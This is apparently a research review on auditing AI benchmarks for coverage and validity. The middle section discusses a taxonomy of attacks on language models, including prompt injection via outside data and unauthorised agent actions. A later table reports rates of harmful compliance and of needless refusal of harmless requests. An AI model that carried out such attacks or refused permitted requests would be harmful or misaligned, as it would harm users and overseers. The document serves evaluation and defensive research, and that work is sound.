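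For coding agents, the text of a request is only a small part of the task. "Fix the failing test" could take a minute in one project and a day in another, and a distance computed only from the text misses that difference. To capture the rest of the task, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the files and software that each user had before the session began. To check the result, they reran the original agent's commands and compared the outputs with the originals. Agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

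### Why some tests should not resemble traffic

A faithful sample of traffic repeats whatever the traffic repeats. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, faced this when they built a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly requests to a company's language models. Many requests came from templates in which only a name or number changed. They compared several ways of sampling, including these three:

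| Sampling method | Variety of prompts | Mismatch with traffic by application | Mismatch by type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Repeatedly adding the most different prompt | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Limiting each template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Variety is the average TF-IDF distance between prompts, and mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon distance from the full traffic. The random sample matched the traffic almost exactly but contained many near-copies, which also lower the effective sample size. The third method gives each template places in the benchmark in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. The resulting benchmark is more varied, but its unweighted average score no longer estimates how well a model handles the average request.

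The conflict is sharper for rare and serious failures. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 prompts, a benchmark of 2,100 prompts will show no harm 81% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts, or about 300,000 if the rate were 1 in 100,000. Simulated deployments are large, but they can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure.

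Deliberately searching for failures can provide much stronger evidence with less testing. Suppose a skilled team could get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team gets none from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. The team's success rates are only illustrative, and estimating them would require trying the same attack on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

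Traffic is still useful for estimating how much a rare failure matters. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is about dangerous chemistry and that a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 of these, for an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain one failure on average. A test with 5,000 requests about dangerous chemistry would produce about 50, and multiplying its failure rate by the topic's share of traffic, 1/1,000, gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for estimating rare risks.

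The calculation works only if the test's requests resemble the dangerous requests people actually make, so Kaur's point about the missing collection of real attacks applies here too. It also assumes that the share of such requests stays the same, but a more capable model may attract new uses that don't appear in past conversations.

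## Whether these audits make benchmarks better and their claims sounder

SWE-Bench looks incomplete in different ways depending on what an auditor compares it with. Bohacek and colleagues compared it with a dictionary of SAE features and found little on compilers or computer security. Shi and colleagues compared it with real coding sessions and found too much debugging. An engineer comparing it with a university syllabus might complain that no task involves designing a program from scratch. All three complaints can be right, so anyone improving a benchmark has to decide what it should cover before writing new items.

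### Coverage of what?

A feature dictionary provides tens of thousands of concepts without anyone listing them by hand, and the same concepts can be used for every benchmark. But it contains only what one model represents and one SAE happened to separate. User traffic shows how often people need each thing, which a dictionary can't. However, the traffic contains few rare requests, and none that people will start making only when models improve. An expert taxonomy can include things absent from every benchmark, chat log and feature dictionary, but the experts may forget something or divide the subject arbitrarily.

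Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a taxonomy to audit benchmarks of attacks on language models. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the attacks described in 932 papers, merged different names for the same attack, and sorted the resulting 2,521 groups into a taxonomy of 507 types. They added 106 of these types, which none of the papers described, from other security literature and from their own reasoning about what an attacker could do.

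The team then arranged the types in a matrix of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims, which are to produce harmful output, cause unauthorised actions, obtain private information or disrupt a service. These aims come from STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying security threats. The six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as a filter on the user's input or the model's ability to tell its user's instructions from outside data.

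The researchers used each benchmark's documentation to place HarmBench and two benchmarks for tool-using agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, in the matrix. Together these three covered 6 of the 24 cells, and AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT added no others. One row was empty because no benchmark tested attacks that make a service slow, expensive or unavailable, and one column was empty because none tested attacks on a model's internal workings.

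The size of the gap depends on how one counts. The figures below come from the team's matrix:

| What counts as covered | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Cells with at least one tested method | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Cells with at least five methods or a dedicated suite | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Attack types in those six cells | 409 of 507 (81%) |
| Attack types in those four cells | 278 of 507 (55%) |

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because counting types favors benchmarks that test whatever researchers already study most. That is a fair objection to the 81%, but counting cells assumes that all 24 matter equally. Both counts also overstate how much the benchmarks test. HarmBench's 18 methods fall in four cells that contain 364 attack types, so it can directly test at most about 5% of those types.

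The taxonomy itself has no attack type for stealing information through instructions hidden in outside data, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for this. The team attributes the empty cell to the limits of its collection of papers. The team also says that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but its own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the others.

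The empty row is more reliable than the exact counts. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same row for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%.

#### Could a feature audit have found the same gap?

A feature audit might have found part of it. If a dictionary has a feature for overloaded servers and no item activates it, the audit would list it as absent, and someone might realise that the benchmarks ignore attacks on availability. But this would work only if the subject were visible in the text. The audit could miss a prompt that makes a model write far more than it needs to, because such a prompt could look like an ordinary puzzle. It could also count a prompt that mentions an overloaded server but doesn't put any load on one.

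Attacks on a model's internals are even harder to find this way. Some alter activations directly, so the missing part of the test isn't text that an SAE could encode.

Filling the empty row would also take more than new prompts. Iyer and colleagues explain that a benchmark for disrupted services would have to record the token count, time and cost of each request, and state how many requests the attacker can make. A feature audit examines only the items, so it can't show that a benchmark lacks the right measurements. User traffic wouldn't help much either without a public collection of real attacks.

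But the matrix's 24 cells are far too coarse to show that a single subject is missing, whereas features did show that the Cuban Missile Crisis was absent from MMLU. A sensible audit of an attack benchmark could start with the matrix and then use features to look for narrow subjects within each cell.

### Does filling the gaps help?

The best evidence that missing features matter comes from training data. *Less is Enough*, released in February 2026, measures the coverage of a dataset against a large collection of texts related to the same task, which it calls anchor data. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of task-relevant features active in the anchor data, and $F_{\text{gen}}$ the set active in the generated data, then

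$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{gen}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

FAC stands for feature activation coverage. To raise it, *Less is Enough* follows five steps:

1. Run the anchor data and a smaller starting dataset through an SAE, taking each feature's maximum over the tokens.
2. Have GPT-4o mini decide which features are relevant to the task. It kept a feature for questions about robbery when the task was to detect toxic requests, and rejected one for the word "According".
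3. List the relevant features that are active in the anchor data but missing from the starting dataset.
4. For each one, have a language model write a few texts from the feature's label. Pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and use the pair as examples for writing more.
5. Keep only the new texts that activate the feature strongly enough.

The researchers then trained models on the results. The table shows three of their four tasks, with all figures as percentages. The score for detecting toxic requests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most toxic requests with few false alarms. Reward modelling means predicting which reply people prefer. The last column is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

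| Training data | Toxic requests | Reward modelling | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 | 7.2 |
| Best of seven other generation methods | 58.8 | 72.8 | 11.3 |
| Generated for missing features | 62.6 | 76.2 | 20.3 |

The method also came first on the fourth task, steering a model's behaviour. The gain in following instructions is large, but the lead over the best rival on toxic requests is within the margins of error. In a separate comparison of models, Llama 3.1 8B started from the same 39.0 on toxic requests but reached only 49.1, about the same as with the full human-annotated dataset. Settings such as the number of examples per feature probably explain much of the difference between the two results.

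On toxic requests, coverage and performance had a correlation of 0.95. This alone doesn't show that coverage improved performance, because a method designed to raise coverage could do well for other reasons, such as more careful prompts. In a more convincing second experiment, the team generated 200 examples each time but spread them over 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Performance rose at every step.

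The features didn't have to come from the model the team was training. Qwen2 7B improved by 1.6 to 5.1 points more with Llama's features than with its own. The method may be less suited to mathematics and programming, where the researchers report only preliminary results. They suggest that features from a single layer may not capture reasoning that depends on many layers.

#### Safer, or just less cautious?

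*Qwen-Scope* used a similar procedure to teach a model which requests to refuse. It selected features that a language model judged relevant to safety, wrote harmful and harmless requests based on the features' labels, and kept only the requests that activated their target features. The finished set activated 99.74% of the target features, which isn't surprising because the method discards requests that miss their targets.

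The team trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus one of several sets of safety data. Safety accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of harmful requests the model resisted and the share of harmless requests it answered.

| Safety training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
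| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 for chosen features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the feature-based mixture came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000. But its whole gain over random synthetic data came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. The advantage would disappear if a harmful reply counted about four times as heavily as a needless refusal. *Qwen-Scope* describes feature coverage as only a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

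#### What carries over to test sets

Both studies show that a language model can write texts to activate a chosen feature, and that an SAE can check the result. Benchmark builders could produce items for a missing feature in the same way. In the experiment with 200 examples, covering more features changed how well a model performed, which gives some reason to think that features differ in more than wording.

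The researchers could judge new training data by whether a model trained on it did better on an established test. New test items can't be checked this way, because a rise or fall in a model's score doesn't show whether the items are any good. Judging the items requires an outside standard, such as performance on real work.

Test items also have to meet requirements that training examples don't. A few mistakes among thousands of training examples may do little harm, but every mistake in an answer key penalizes models that answer correctly. An item can activate the intended feature and still have a wrong key or unsuitable difficulty. For example, an item about legal obligation could activate the right feature but be so easy that every model solves it, which would raise the coverage figure without adding any information about the models.

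Contamination is also a risk. If developers generate training data from the labels of missing features, and testers generate questions from the same labels, many test questions may closely resemble the training examples.

### Revising a benchmark

The direct test would be to revise a benchmark after a feature or embedding audit and check whether the new version predicts anything better. Published examples are hard to find. Bohacek and colleagues suggest generating items for underrepresented features, either by giving the features' labels to a language model or by amplifying the features while it writes, but they leave this to future work. Arena-Hard-Auto, which was built using embedding clusters, is perhaps the closest case, but it was a new benchmark, not a revision.

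Benchmark repairs that followed other kinds of audit suggest that new items would need an audit too. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes how Balepur and colleagues had three language models rewrite TruthfulQA questions, with the detected flaws as feedback. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

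When researchers remove bad items instead, comparisons with random selections of the same size show how much rankings change by chance. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* argues that these comparisons can't show that correcting the flaws caused a change in rankings, because the remaining items may also differ in content and difficulty. Stronger evidence would come from comparing each original item with its repaired version, keeping the same mix of tasks, and running every model again.

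*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks on applying written rules, explains that researchers can rescore old responses after correcting an answer key or a scoring program, because the question hasn't changed. If they restore missing text or change the decision the model must make, they need new responses. For instance, one airline problem didn't specify how to allocate baggage allowances. Adding an instruction to minimise the cost removes the ambiguity but changes the task, so it requires new responses.

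Builders can drop near-duplicates after a redundancy audit and recalculate the old scores, but filling a gap always requires running models on new items. They should report scores on those items separately at first, so that readers can still compare new models with old ones on the original set.

The audit may need correcting too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined two models on five benchmarks and withheld judgment on whether any of the benchmarks were valid, partly because two of its planned checks weren't yet in place. It recommends that auditors publish a log of the errors they found in their own work, how they fixed each one, and how much each fix changed the main result. For a feature audit, such a log could show how many features first reported as missing turned out to be present when somebody read the items.

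### Broader but less relevant

Adding items can also damage a benchmark. Suppose a test has 1,000 arithmetic problems and a model solves 80% of them. An audit finds that compliance law, museums and roleplay are missing, so the builders add 500 questions on those subjects, and the model answers half of them correctly. Its score falls to 70%, although it is as good at arithmetic as before. The coverage figure has improved, but the score now depends partly on subjects unrelated to arithmetic.

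This is a serious risk because, for each benchmark that Bohacek and colleagues audited, Gemini classified only 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's features as relevant. At the low end, only about 5 of every 100 items written for randomly chosen features would be relevant to the benchmark.

One reply is to filter the features first, as *Less is Enough* and *Qwen-Scope* both do. A filter prevents the most obvious mistakes, but the resulting relevance figure, like a coverage figure, depends on the dictionary as well as the benchmark. With Gemma's features, the share counted as relevant ranged from 8.2% to 53.1%, with the highest for Natural Questions. With Llama's features, the share for Natural Questions can't have exceeded 34.5%.

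Bohacek and colleagues counted a concept as relevant if it could plausibly help or hurt accuracy. By that criterion, a distracting story in an arithmetic problem is relevant, and so is a cue that gives away the answer, though neither is part of arithmetic. A better criterion for the filter would be whether a competent person would expect the test to include the concept.

The other reply is expert review, in which experts could define the construct and its main parts before they see the list of missing features, so that the list doesn't influence the definition. At a minute per feature, reading the relevant Llama features would take about 37 hours for WinoGrande (about 2,200 features) and 260 hours for Vectara (about 15,600). Grouping the features into themes, as Bohacek and colleagues recommend, would make the review much shorter. Several experts should do the review, because they will disagree.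 In the attack audit, two people who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time.

Benchmark builders don't have to fill every gap they find. Iyer and colleagues propose that builders choose the cells within a benchmark's intended scope, write tests for those, and record which cells are outside it. Recording a gap takes almost no work and doesn't change what the benchmark is meant to measure.

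### What an audit adds to a claim about ability

The audit supports describing SWE-Bench as a test of fixing reported problems in twelve Python projects, as judged by unit tests, rather than as a test of "software engineering". None of the projects is a compiler or a security tool. This narrower description is a claim about content validity, and anyone can check it against the list of projects.

The coverage figures don't measure whether the score reflects programming ability. They would be the same if a model had memorised a published fix or written a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. Fresh problems can help rule out memorisation, and more thorough tests can catch bad patches. Ablations such as those in Benchmark Profiling could show which abilities a model's score depends on, if researchers can establish that the ablations remove the right ability.

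Scores from many models provide another kind of evidence. If a benchmark measures a particular ability, its scores should agree with scores on other tests of that ability (*convergent validity*) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). Kearns developed a test of this that accounts for model size, using results from 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

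The method assumes that a few unobserved abilities explain the scores. If model $j$ has $n_j$ parameters, its abilities $f_j$ and its scores $b_j$ are

$$f_j = w \ln n_j + \varepsilon_j \qquad\qquad b_j = L f_j + e_j$$

The weights $w$ describe how each ability grows with size, and $L$ describes how much each task depends on each ability. The terms $\varepsilon_j$ and $e_j$ allow for differences that size and ability don't explain. Before fitting the model, Kearns transforms the scores so that accuracy can follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100%.

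An ordinary version, without the size term or the S-shaped transformation, found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. The new version, which has both features, found three substantial factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the transformation but no size term found almost the same three, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and all three new factors are still correlated with size.

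The thesis also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. For each task, Kearns fitted the prediction on the lower-scoring 80% of models and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

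Like a content audit, this approach needs both scores and content. To interpret the first factor, Kearns looked at the tasks most closely linked to it, which include counting objects and understanding dates, and described them as simple enumeration and parsing. The analysis was exploratory, so other researchers would need to test the proposed abilities on new data. It also covers only multiple-choice puzzles, which reveal little about how a model behaves in realistic work.

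Combining the two kinds of evidence would show how much the gap in SWE-Bench matters. Researchers could run the same models on SWE-Bench and on a new set of compiler and security tasks, then estimate the abilities that explain both sets of scores. If SWE-Bench scores predicted the new results well among models of similar size, the missing projects would matter little for ranking models. If the new tasks depended on a separate ability, researchers would have to test that ability directly, however much SWE-Bench scores improved.
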